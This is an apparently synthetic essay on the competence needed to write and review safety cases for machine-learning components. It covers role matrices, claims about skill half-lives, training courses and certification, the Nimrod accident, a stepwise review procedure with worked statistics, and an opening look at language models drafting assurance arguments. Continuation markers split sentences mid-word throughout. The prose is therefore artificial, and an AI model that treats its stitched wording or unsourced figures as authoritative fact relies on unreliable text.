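The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) gives advice to use alongside such standards. Its ten "pillars of assurance" include data, verification and human factors, but not competence, which comes up under security, together with access control. The use of new engineering disciplines comes under human factors. Osborne and Nicholson argue that the existing frameworks for managing safety competence are unfit for technologies such as machine learning.

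### A matrix for five roles

Osborne and Nicholson propose a model for building a better framework. An organisation starts from its tasks, works out the competence each task needs, compares that with what its staff can do, and records how it fills the gaps. They call the model preliminary and say it still needs validation, but starting from tasks is sensible because a method such as AMLAS already lists them.

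The matrix below applies the idea to a conventional detector or classifier. "Unaided" means nobody needs to check the work before the team relies on it.

| Role | Must do unaided | May do under supervision | Need only understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Work out how a wrong output could hurt someone. Check whether a model that meets the ML safety requirements would also meet the system's. Write the argument, including the doubts. | Calculate how many trials a claim needs. Choose between models that all pass. | How training works, and why a low training loss isn't enough |
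| ML engineer | Keep the data sets apart. Train and compare models. Explain what a score can hide. | Turn a system safety requirement into a measurable property. Predict the model's mistakes in use. | How the hazard analysis led to each limit |
| Domain expert | Choose the conditions that matter, such as grades of fog or types of scanner. Recognise data that don't resemble the place of use. | Write labelling rules. Put objections to a draft argument in writing. | What a confidence threshold does, and how an average can hide one bad condition |
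| Assessor | Find steps where the evidence could be true and the claim false. Recalculate results from raw counts. Reject a case. | Rerun tests on the developers' equipment | How to build a comparable model |
| Approving manager | Decide how much risk the organisation will accept. Ask what the claim excludes and what would reopen the decision. Refuse a release. | Trace one claim down to its evidence, with the assessor's help | Why a clean test result doesn't mean a failure rate of zero |

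The manager's row is easy to neglect because it contains little mathematics, but a manager who didn't know how the detector works could still have asked which of SMIRK's two limits on consecutive missed frames the team had agreed on before the tests.

In a small company, one person can fill several of these roles, but the assessor must not have built the case. A company of three people will probably have to hire an assessor.

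Each entry in the "unaided" column also needs at least two names. If each qualified person has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that nobody is left after two years is about 28% with one such person and about 8% with two who leave independently. The real figure for two is probably somewhat higher, since colleagues sometimes leave together when a project closes.

The matrix describes individuals, so it also needs to name who is responsible for each point where one role's work feeds into another's. For example, it must name either the road expert or the ML engineer as the person responsible for asking whether fog undermines the calculation of how often signs are missed.

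### Why most projects couldn't name the skills they needed

Osborne and Nicholson's discussion paper is unpublished and seems to date from about 2022. Its most striking evidence comes from York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which produced AMLAS. The programme asked its demonstrator projects to report every quarter which knowledge, skills and behaviours their work required. Most couldn't, even with prompting and support.

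Osborne and Nicholson conclude that development organisations can't currently identify their own training needs. But the engineers may have had the skills and been unable to put them into words, like the surgeons who left out most of their decisions when they taught an operation. If so, the projects needed interviews about past cases rather than training, but the paper doesn't contain enough detail to tell. The engineers might also have answered a more concrete question, such as what nearly went wrong last quarter and who noticed.

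Osborne and Nicholson also searched for published help. Of the 42 documents they read, only 20 had any relevant information about adopting new technology safely. They then checked university prospectuses from Britain, Europe and North America and found only two institutions that taught the safety of such technology above an introductory level. One was the University of Hertfordshire, where risk assessment and related topics made up a seventh of one module. The other was York itself, whose master's course in safety-critical systems could take 20 people a year.

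Both authors worked at York, so they had a stake in finding a shortage of courses like York's. They also give no figure to support "most". But the finding about the projects reflects poorly on their own programme, which makes it easier to believe.

### Do technical skills halve in value every two and a half years?

Osborne and Nicholson also repeat a claim that skills have a "half-life" of about five years, and more technical skills only two and a half. Taken literally, at the shorter half-life an engineer would keep a quarter of her technical skill after five years and a sixteenth after ten. Some of the safety practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had worked for more than 35 years, and would have kept about one part in 16,000 of their original technical skill.

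The York paper took the shorter figure from *Workplace 4.0* (Leesakul, Oostveen and colleagues, 2022), which had taken it from earlier work. *Workplace 4.0* studied how people in manufacturing respond to robots and other digital technology, and didn't measure how quickly skills go out of date.

*The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap*, a 2019 IBM report by LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues, put the half-life of a skill at five years and "even shorter for technical skills". Its only reference for this was *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017), a World Economic Forum opinion article that introduces the five-year figure with the word "if" and offers no data for it. SHRM's *Employers Need to Broaden Strategies to Close Skills Gap* then made the figure look like a research finding by attributing it to IBM's survey of more than 5,250 executives, but IBM's own reference doesn't support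 that attribution.

The number was in circulation well before 2017. In *John Seely Brown* (2013), a TD Magazine interview, the former head of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre also put the half-life at about five years, again without data. Kruchten (2008) did check, going through 50 items from old software material, such as the OS/2 operating system, and judging that perhaps three were still important. That would fit a half-life of five years if the material was about 20 years old, since 50 halved four times is about three. But the items were mostly products and fashions, and Kruchten suspected that a few ideas from his education, such as modularity, had lasted.

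The idea that technical knowledge has a half-life may come from engineering education. Smerdon describes a group of experts who estimated how long it would take for half of an engineer's technical knowledge to become obsolete. ERE's *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills* traces the half-life to a paper from May 1969, which estimated it from how quickly course names changed in five engineering programmes. Course names are a weak measure, since a university can rename a course and teach the same material. The paper appears to be an article by a Dr Zelikoff. By September, a reader had suggested in ATD's *Letters to the Editor* (1969) that Zelikoff might have misinterpreted some of the data.

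The figure of two and a half years has no visible measurement behind it, so an organisation shouldn't plan its training around it. Osborne and Nicholson even give evidence against it in the York paper, where they write that the core techniques of safety engineering, and the skills that go with them, have not changed significantly in 20 years.

Some knowledge dates quickly. An engineer who learned one version of a detector's software may need to relearn it within a couple of years, but the reason for keeping verification data away from developers will be the same in 2046. Osborne and Nicholson suggest that professional bodies review titles such as Chartered Engineer every five years, with criteria strict enough to keep the review from becoming a formality. That may be a good idea, but within an organisation it makes more sense to recheck people when something relevant changes, such as the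 type of model, or when they haven't done the task for a long time.

### The courses on offer

Two British providers offer short courses that cover the safety of AI in enough depth to be useful here.

| | York | Adelard |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three days on campus, plus 15 hours of self-study. An optional assessment takes about 65 hours. | One day online, from 10:00 to 16:30 |
| Price per person | £2,250 | £900 plus VAT |
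| Dates | 4–6 May 2027 | 7 July and 2 September 2026 |
| Content | Hazards of autonomous systems, basics of supervised and reinforcement learning, building a safety case, human factors, law and ethics, assurance after deployment | Basics of AI, standards, limits of specification and testing, hazard and task analysis, human oversight, safety culture |
| Practice | Group exercises on case studies | Discussion of one fictional system throughout the day |

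According to the University of York's *AI and Autonomous Systems Safety (AISS)* page, people can take the course on its own or count it towards a postgraduate award. York also runs a part-time MSc in Safety-Critical Systems and, according to its *Safe AI and Autonomous Systems Training* page, tailors training for companies and regulators. The MSc is the better choice for someone who will lead the practice, though its capacity was small when Osborne and Nicholson wrote. It then included a ten-credit module on assuring autonomous systems that use machine learning, which York planned to double in size.

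Adelard's one-day course, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence in high-integrity systems*, is advertised as giving "a better understanding" of the subject. That is a realistic aim for one day, and it corresponds to the right-hand column of the matrix. The course would suit an approving manager or a domain expert who has to follow a discussion about test data.

York's aims are more ambitious, since participants should be able to show how to provide a compelling safety case by the end. If a teaching day lasts seven hours, the teaching and self-study take 36 hours in total, which is less than the optional assessment takes. The assessment is also the only part that requires individual graded work. An employer who pays £2,250 but doesn't give the engineer time for the assessment will know only that she attended.

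Neither course can teach someone the hazards of her employer's system or how its teams hand work to each other. Both are also too short for her to make the same kind of mistake on three different cases and have an expert correct it each time, which is probably how most people learn to spot a bad inference. The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found a similar gap when they studied the skills of AI auditors. Firms relied on in-house training because relevant courses were expensive and had too little practical use for auditors.

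### An in-house programme

An organisation can build its own training programme from safety cases it already has. The suggested order is to study a complete case, finish a half-finished one, find planted faults in another, work on a live case under supervision, and finally take a test on an unseen case. The supporting research comes mainly from mathematics teaching and workplace training. None of it involved safety cases, so this order is worth trying but may not work.

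The trainee first studies a finished case together with its decision records. At each step, she explains in her own words why the lower claims support the upper one. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), Sweller and Cooper found that students who studied worked solutions later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had spent their time solving problems. The benefit was limited to problems with the same structure. A trainee who has studied only the stop-sign detector may struggle with a case for software that looks for cancer on tissue scans, so the programme should include at least two worked cases from different fields.

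To make a half-finished case, the supervisor first removes the last part of the argument. The trainee might receive everything up to the test results and have to argue what those results support. In the next case, the test plan is missing too, so she also has to decide how many trials to run and where to get the data. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (2003), combined this gradual removal of steps with prompts that asked learners to identify the principle behind each step. Learners did better on both familiar and unfamiliar problems, and needed no extra time. For a safety case, the prompt could be "How could the evidence be true and the claim false?"

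The planted faults come third because trainees are more likely to benefit from them once they know the subject. Große and Renkl, in *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), found that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped people who already knew the subject well. Weaker learners needed someone to point out the errors. If a trainee struggles, her supervisor should therefore mark the faults and ask her to explain them instead of finding them.

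Here is part of an invented case for the tissue-scan software:

| Entry in the case | What the trainee should notice |
|---|---|
| None of the verification scans appears in the training data. | Many come from patients whose other scans are in the training data. The model may do worse on new patients. |
| The software misses fewer than 10% of cancers. In testing, it missed 3 out of 60. | That is 5%, but with 95% confidence the result only supports a miss rate below about 12%. |
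| A pathologist checks the software's output. | The hospital sends the pathologist only the scans that the software has marked, so nobody would see a cancer it missed. |
| The team chose the confidence threshold that gave the best balance of errors on the verification scans. | The team has used the verification scans for tuning, so they can no longer serve as an independent test. |
| Half of the test scans show cancer, far more than the hospital sees. | This is not a fault. The proportion doesn't affect the miss rate, provided that the cancers themselves are typical. |

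The last row is a decoy, with no real flaw to find. Without a few decoys, a trainee could get full marks by objecting to everything, and an assessor who did that in practice would be little use.

In the fourth step, the trainee takes on one stage of a live case, such as writing the data requirements. She makes each decision and writes down her reasons before the supervisor gives an opinion. If the supervisor speaks first, the trainee will usually agree, and neither of them will find out what she would have decided on her own. The supervisor remains responsible for the result.

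Training also tends to be wasted at this point, because people return to their normal work and stop using it. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Behavior Modeling Training* (2005), Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan examined 117 studies of training by demonstration and practice. Trainees used their new skills at work most when they had seen bad examples as well as good ones, when their managers had also had the training, and when the workplace rewarded using them. So the approving manager should work through at least the first case too. The manager also has to set aside time for the fourth step, or the engineers will see it as a distraction from their main job, as one manufacturer in the NHS Digital review feared.

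### Assessing people by what they do

At the end of the programme, the trainee works alone on a case she has never seen. A written exam would be cheaper, but it may miss the difference that matters, as the written test did in Campbell and colleagues' study of the airway operation.

The task should match the role. A safety engineer might write the argument from a hazard analysis and a set of test results. An assessor might review a finished case with planted faults. An approving manager might get a one-page summary that omits an important exclusion, and have half an hour to question its writer.

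The number of faults affects how well the test separates good candidates from poor ones. Suppose a good candidate has a 90% chance of finding each fault and a poor one has a 50% chance. If there are four faults and the pass mark is three, the good candidate passes about 95% of the time, but the poor one also passes about 31% of the time:

P(poor candidate passes) = (4 + 1) / 2⁴ = 5/16 ≈ 0.31

With eight faults and a pass mark of seven, the poor candidate's chance of passing falls to 9/256, or about 3.5%. The good candidate's chance also falls, to about 81%, so the organisation should allow a second attempt on a different case. The calculation assumes that all the faults are equally hard and that finding one doesn't help with the others, which is only roughly true.

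A total score can also hide a serious miss, as a detector's average score can. A candidate could find seven small faults and overlook the one that would kill somebody. Each case should therefore include one or two faults that a candidate must find to pass. The marker should count false objections separately.

Someone other than the supervisor should mark the work, and the organisation needs to check that two markers reach the same verdict. It also has to keep writing new cases, because staff will soon learn what the planted faults are.

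Passing should authorise a person for particular entries in the matrix, such as "may check ML safety requirements for camera-based detectors unaided". A project manager couldn't tell from a general title like "AI safety engineer" whether the holder has ever worked with radar or patient data.

### Should someone certify individuals now?

A customer or regulator has little reason to trust an employer's own assessment of its staff's competence. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government considered three external marks of quality: certification or registration of individuals, certification of the processes that firms use (such as a bias audit), and accreditation of the firms themselves.

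The government judged that individual professional status had the most potential in the near term. Firms could use it to show customers that they employ qualified people. Newcomers, who have little guidance at present, would know which training was worth paying for. The roadmap notes that certificates in AI assurance already exist but that their quality is hard to establish. None comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

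The alternatives also have problems. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive. Certification under a comparable cybersecurity scheme took six months to a year on average. Certifying a process could also lead people to think that experts agree on a method when they don't, and make it harder for firms to change that method later. Accrediting firms depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow.

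Yet the roadmap also warned that it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body and a professional standard for individuals. Certifying individuals depends on good training courses, and nobody has settled where AI assurance ends and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work begins. For safety cases, examiners also need an agreed standard of good work, and Paterson and colleagues still list basic matters as open questions.

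Certificates can also lead people to check an engineer's credentials instead of the work. Osborne and Nicholson cite a 2010 study of aircraft regulation by the sociologist John Downer, who found that the US Federal Aviation Administration couldn't hire and keep enough experts to understand the increasingly complex technology, so it quietly assessed the people who built the aircraft instead of the aircraft. A hospital that can't judge a safety case would be similarly tempted to accept it because a certified engineer had signed it. That would be a poor reason, because highly qualified people make many of the errors in published safety cases.

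The argument for a general certificate in writing safety cases for learned components looks weak for now. A better first step would be a shared set of test cases with planted faults, so that several employers could use them and compare results. If people who do well on the test cases also do better work, a certificate could be based on those test cases.

The government has started with the groundwork. In June 2026 it launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five areas of work, each with something to deliver in the first year:

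- a framework of skills and competencies for AI assurance professionals
- a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process
- requirements for the information that assurers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' frameworks
- recommendations on how to build the profession, including the choice between certification and registration

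techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* describes the code, the framework and the information requirements as building blocks for a future certification scheme. The founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had examined the subject a year earlier. As the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) explains, making an occupation a profession usually involves training or certification, and can also involve codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices.

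A register may be set up well before any test of skill. BCS expects that people will probably use a register to show that they follow the code of ethics. An entry would then be evidence that someone had promised to follow the code, but not that they could tell a good argument from a bad one. Its value would also depend on whether people can be removed from the register. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, recommends that professional associations vet applicants, handle complaints and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases.

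It is also unclear how much the skills framework will help with safety cases. BCS says the consortium should consider frameworks from neighbouring fields, and names cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. The list omits system safety engineering, and no founding member is devoted to it, although the IET has had a code of practice on the competence of safety practitioners since at least 2017. An organisation that needs people who can write or judge a safety case should therefore fill in its own matrix without waiting for the consortium.

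## Reviewing a case when few reviewers know machine learning

Even after training, an organisation will have few people who can judge a learned component, so most of its safety-case reviewers will be generalists. They can do more of the work than they might expect. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* observes that people often overlook the skill of criticising a safety case, though they widely recognise the skill of building one. The manual's main example is an aircraft with no learned component, whose safety case contained errors that any mechanic could have found.

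### How Nimrod's safety case got past three organisations

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct, most probably after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

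The review's executive summary describes what each organisation did. BAE Systems, the contractor, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the duct fire hazard, H73, which was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and didn't read the reports carefully either. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

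All three assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork about something everybody thought they knew.

Finding the errors in the Nimrod safety case took no rare expertise. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in a part of the aircraft that had neither. It also stated that the duct was used only while the engines started, when it was routinely used throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously.

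A reviewer could have done that sum quickly by hand, and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected the other two errors. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that hardly anyone at their base knew the safety case existed. The review recommended that the armed forces write and maintain their own safety cases, with front-line operators and maintainers playing a major role. It called for succinct, "document-lite" safety cases, but its recommendations on them set no page limit. Haddon-Cave thought that consultants often padded safety cases to justify an invoice.

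The people responsible were also short of time. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how a drive to cut costs by 20% distracted the project team from the safety case. An organisation that asks people to review a case on top of their normal work should expect some of them to sign it without reading it.

### Six steps, and who can do each

A review should begin with the checks that take the least effort, because they may show that the case isn't ready for the more demanding ones. The CAA's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's civil aviation regulator, starts by confirming that a case is suitable for assessment. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, warns its inspectors that it may be inappropriate to assess a case until its top claims are clear.

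| Step | A trained generalist can | An ML specialist should |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the case is complete | Find the top claim, the conditions of use, the assumptions and the evidence under every lowest claim. Match dates and version numbers. | Do nothing yet |
| 2. Test each inference | Ask how the lower claims could be true and the upper one false, wherever the step concerns hazards, people or the rest of the system | Do the same for steps from a model's score to its behaviour in use |
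| 3. Test the evidence | Recalculate results from raw counts. Look through a sample of the test images. Ask operators whether the description is right. | Check how the developers kept the data sets apart. Rerun a test. |
| 4. Raise defeaters | Write down doubts about use, weather, maintenance and staffing | Write down doubts about the data, the training and the score |
| 5. Record how each was answered | Keep the list, and chase the authors for replies | Accept or reject the technical replies |
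| 6. Decide | Recommend a decision to the approving manager | State in writing which questions they examined |

For the first step, a generalist can use a checklist. ONR lists eight qualities of a good safety case: complete, intelligible, valid, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced and forward thinking. "Valid" means that the case matches the actual plant, so a reviewer has to inspect the plant. A reviewer who checked only the documents would have accepted the Nimrod safety case's claim of a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have.

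A generalist is most likely to defer to an expert at the second step. They may accept a sentence such as "the loss converged, so the model is ready for verification" because it sounds like something a specialist would understand. "The loss converged" means only that further training had stopped reducing the model's errors on its training examples. The reviewer should write "I don't see why this follows" and leave the claim open. ONR tells inspectors to consult specialists when they can't see how a complex argument that balances risks across several fields leads to its conclusion.

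In the fourth step, a doubt has to be specific enough for somebody to answer. A reviewer who writes "None of the test drives took place after snow" will get either the date of a drive that did or an admission that there wasn't one. "The data may be biased" is too vague and will get only general reassurance.

Slides by Robin Bloomfield of the security company NCC Group (2024) suggest recording the decision in a short first-person statement. It begins "On the basis of this case" and ends with the evaluator's judgement, for instance that the system is adequately safe. The statement should also list what the evaluator read, because this makes it harder to give a judgement without having read any of the reports.

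### Where the specialist's hours should go

If a specialist has 16 hours to review a case with 40 claims and starts at page one, she may spend most of that time on hazard tables that others could have checked. Someone else should therefore read the case first and sort the claims into those that seem sound and those that raise questions. A language model could also do this first reading, with the precautions covered in a later section.

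The generalist then ranks the questions by how much harm would follow if the claim were false, and drops any whose answer couldn't change the decision. The generalist should send each remaining question to a machine-learning reviewer with its evidence. A reviewer might need an hour to answer "Could the detector have seen these junctions during training?" with the two lists of locations attached, whereas a request like "Please review the data chapter" could take days.

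Some questions should go to the specialist even when the generalist sees no problem, such as how the developers separated the data, whether the score measures what matters for the safety requirement, and what changed the last time anyone retrained the model. A mistake in any of these can undermine every test result in the case, and someone without machine-learning training may not recognise it.

The specialist should also spend about a quarter of her time on claims that the generalist has passed, chosen at random. Suppose that the generalist passed all 40 claims and that four of them are wrong. If the specialist rechecks eight, her chance of picking at least one of the four is

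1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.61

assuming that she recognises a wrong claim when she sees it. That is far from certain to expose the problem, but over several reviews it will show whether the organisation can trust the generalist's sorting.

A reviewer who knows machine learning is probably most useful before the tests begin, when the team can fix a flaw in the verification plan by editing a document. If she first finds the flaw in the results, the team has to gather the data again or argue that the flaw doesn't matter, and by then it will have a strong motive to believe that argument.

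### One claim and three defeaters

One claim to try this on is that the stop-sign detector recognises the sign too late for normal braking in fewer than 1% of approaches. It was too late once in 473 approaches, which is barely enough evidence to support the claim with 95% confidence. The reviewers and their findings below are invented.

| Defeater | Raised by | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is about version 4.2, but the test report is dated a week before that version existed. | Generalist, step 1 | The verifiers replayed the recorded footage through version 4.2. It was late once, on the same approach. | Answered |
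| The detector may have learned some of these junctions instead of the signs. | ML specialist, step 3 | 38 approaches were at junctions that appear in the training images. The team replaced them with 38 at new junctions, none of them late. | Answered |
| Approaches on the same day share the same weather and light, so they aren't independent. | Generalist, step 4 | The team believes the effect is small but can't measure it. | Unresolved |

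The generalist found the mismatched dates without knowing anything about neural networks, but the specialist was needed to confirm that replaying the footage was a fair test. It was fair because a person had driven the car, so the detector's output had no effect on what the camera recorded. If the detector had been controlling the brakes, a new version would have slowed the car at different moments, and the old footage would have been misleading.

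The second defeater was more serious. Without the 38 suspect approaches, the evidence was one late recognition in 435. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of a result that good would be

0.99⁴³⁵ + 435 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴³⁴ ≈ 0.068

which is above the permitted 0.05. The remaining data supported only a limit of about 1.1%, so the team needed the new approaches. It could fairly replace the old ones because it had excluded them for their location and not for their results. The team had also used up its one permitted failure, so a single late recognition among the 38 would have sunk the claim.

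The third defeater has no such repair. The team made its 473 approaches on about 40 days, or roughly 12 a day. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of trials, m is the number per day and ρ is the correlation between results on the same day. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 473 approaches are worth about 305 independent ones, too few to support the claim with a failure among them. Nobody can estimate ρ from a single failure, so the team's belief that the effect is small may be right, but it isn't evidence.

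The assessor therefore leaves the defeater open and recommends against accepting the claim as written. The approving manager could refuse the release, but in this example she restricts it to 20 cars in different regions, each with a safety driver, for 60 days. The team will count one approach per car per day, chosen in advance, which gives 1,200 approaches. Six or fewer late recognitions would support the 1% limit, again with 95% confidence. Cars in different regions can still meet the same storm, but their approaches should be much less dependent on each other than 12 approaches by one car in an afternoon. The record lists the person who will report the result and the date the permission expires.

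The people who write a safety case shouldn't be able to mark a defeater as answered. Whoever raised it should do that, or the assessor if the two sides can't agree. A review that closes every defeater should also be checked again, especially if all the replies arrived the day before the release.

### What practitioners rely on

This procedure mostly organizes what practitioners already do. In the interviews by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, the most common ways of gaining confidence in a case were peer review, defeaters and comparison with checklists. The 19 practitioners preferred such qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones.

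They also described what keeps people from using such methods. The methods add work, the guidance is poor, and the results are subjective and hard to interpret. Some interviewees doubted whether the methods could be trusted at all.

A written procedure can reduce subjectivity with less effort than it can reduce the other barriers. Two reviewers can each write down whether a reply answers a defeater before they discuss it. If they disagree, the reply probably left something out, or the defeater was too vague. The extra work is harder to avoid. Answering three defeaters on one claim took a replay, 38 more drives and a 60-day trial, and most teams could do that much only for claims on which somebody's life depends.

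The interviews show which methods people use, but not that those methods work. Nimrod's safety case, for example, had formally gone through review despite its faults. Diemert and colleagues ask researchers to confirm that their own methods are trustworthy and to connect them to established practice. An organisation that already trains people on cases with planted faults could start by giving the same faulty case to two groups, one using a checklist and one writing defeaters, and counting the faults each group finds.

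### Why numerical confidence is disputed

A manager weighing a dozen claims would like a number for how confident to be in each, and in the whole case. Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, gives a better reason for wanting one, which is that regulators already allow less work on less critical parts. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives at its strictest level and requires independence for 33 of them. At Level D it sets 26 and requires independence for five. Confidence presumably falls too, but nobody can tell by how much without some measure of it.

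Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Some use Bayesian networks, which pass probabilities up the argument from the evidence to the top claim. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates not knowing whether a claim is true from believing it is false. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such proposals for NASA. They could not reproduce some of the published examples and found that the techniques could give implausible results.

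Graydon and Holloway complained more broadly that supporters rarely tested a technique by experiment or against past cases, and usually offered only one worked example with a plausible answer. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers.

A deliberately crude scheme (not one of the 12) shows how such a calculation can go wrong. Suppose a case needs all ten of its claims to be true, and the scheme averages the reviewer's confidence in them. If the reviewer is certain that nine are true and one is false, the average is 90%, although the case has failed. If the false claim were "the fire hazard from the duct is under control", a manager who saw only the 90% would let the aircraft fly.

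Supporters of newer methods reply that theirs avoid such results. The NCC Group slides describe a "conservative sum of doubts", which has a simple basis in probability. If the top claim follows whenever all the lower claims are true, and dᵢ is the doubt about claim i, then

P(top claim) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

In the example with one false claim, the doubts add up to 1, so the method guarantees nothing. With 20 claims and 1% doubt about each, confidence in the top claim is at least 80%. It would be about 82% if the doubts were independent, but the 80% bound holds even if they aren't. This matters because fog or a dirty lens can undermine several claims at once. A reviewer who isn't sure that the top claim follows from the others can add that doubt to the sum.

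This answers the objection to the arithmetic, but somebody still has to estimate the doubts. A reviewer in 2004 who already believed that the Nimrod was safe would have entered a tiny doubt about H73 and got a reassuring total. It's also often unclear whether a figure such as 90% is the chance that a claim is true or a measure of how well the team has justified it.

According to the slides, the numbers are meant to help explore trade-offs and "not deliver verdict". That limit seems right for now. A team could use the sum to see that one claim contributes half of the total doubt, and have the specialist review that claim. It shouldn't release a product because the total is below some threshold, at least until someone has shown that products whose cases have low totals are safer.

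### Assessors from inside or outside

The Nimrod example doesn't settle whether assessors should be insiders. QinetiQ was an outside assessor and signed off work it hadn't read, but the team that classed hazard H73 as tolerable belonged to the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" in his 2017 speech, although according to his review that team carried out the last phase.

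His advice to bring the work in-house applies to writing the case. The review's executive summary lists independence as one of four general principles. An organisation can follow both by writing its own case and having someone independent judge it.

Internal reviewers know how people really use the system, and they are still there to review later changes, such as a new camera two years on. However, they may share the assumptions behind the safety case, and their promotion may depend on a manager who wants the release. External reviewers share fewer of those assumptions and may be a small company's only source of machine-learning expertise. But they see only what the client shows them, and they may want to be hired again.

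*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, judges its own safety case. Its "case credibility assessment" checks from the top down whether the argument is credible, and from the bottom up whether the evidence is. These checks are close to the second and third steps of the procedure above, and it helps to keep them separate because a case can include excellent test results that its argument doesn't depend on. The paper explains the method but doesn't include the full safety case, so readers can't repeat the assessment. An outside auditor would need the case itself and would have to test some of its claims directly. An audit that only confirmed that Waymo had followed its own method would repeat a fault that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases, whose auditors tended to look at the process and not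 the substance.

For most organisations, a mixture of internal and outside reviewers is probably best. Trained insiders who didn't write the case can do the first reading, and a hired specialist can answer the machine-learning questions. Where a failure could kill someone, an outsider should also make the final assessment. The organisation remains responsible for the case even when it hires outsiders. ONR holds the operator of a nuclear site legally responsible for its safety case and expects the person who owns the case to understand it.

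How useful an outside assessment is depends largely on the contract, as some AI laboratories are also finding with external evaluators. The contract should give the assessor the raw test data and the right to question operators without a manager in the room. It should also set a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict and let the assessor record a dissent that the client can't edit.

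## Using language models to draft and check safety cases

Outside assessors are expensive, and few of them know machine learning. An organisation may hope that a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text, can do some of their work. A current model can produce a well-organised safety argument in minutes. Whether it can replace scarce experts depends on how often such arguments are sound, but researchers have mostly measured other things.

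In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a NASA survey of the evidence, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works that proposed using language models to write arguments, suggest defeaters or put parts of an argument into a formal notation. Only eight described a test of whether the idea worked.

Some of those tests were quizzes about GSN, with answers available in online manuals, and a person who knows the notation can still write a bad argument. Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce a published argument or list of defeaters. Those examples may have been in the models' training data, and most were small academic cases that leave out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that the tools work. They listed 14 open questions, including whether engineers would still notice counterevidence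 and whether the total cost of certification would fall.

They also questioned the usual comparison with a person who has no help. If a model is useful because it has absorbed common patterns and common doubts, giving people a set of patterns and a checklist of doubts might work just as well.

### Filling in patterns

Filling in a pattern looks like the easiest job for a model, because a person has already settled the structure of the argument. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, examined a public collection of 185 cases that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced from patterns, along with five human-written cases for comparison. They paired the elements of each machine-written case with those of the human one, then checked whether the links between paired elements agreed. The machine versions recovered 75% of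 the human elements but did much worse on the links, with an F1 score of 0.50. (F1 combines the share of true links that the model found with the share of its links that were true.)

The 75% is less impressive than it looks because the published definition sets no minimum similarity for a pair. Two elements can match without having much in common, so the score depends mainly on how many elements each case has. The machine-written cases averaged 17.1 elements and the human ones 24.2, a ratio of 0.71, which is close to the reported score. The figure for links has a different problem. The collection contained only the text of the elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add the links afterwards.

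Neither figure measures whether the blanks contain good reasons. A model can copy version numbers, dates and raw counts into a pattern. In the stop-sign case, it might also flag 14 approaches in heavy fog as too few, if somebody recorded the weather.

### Drafting a whole argument from company documents

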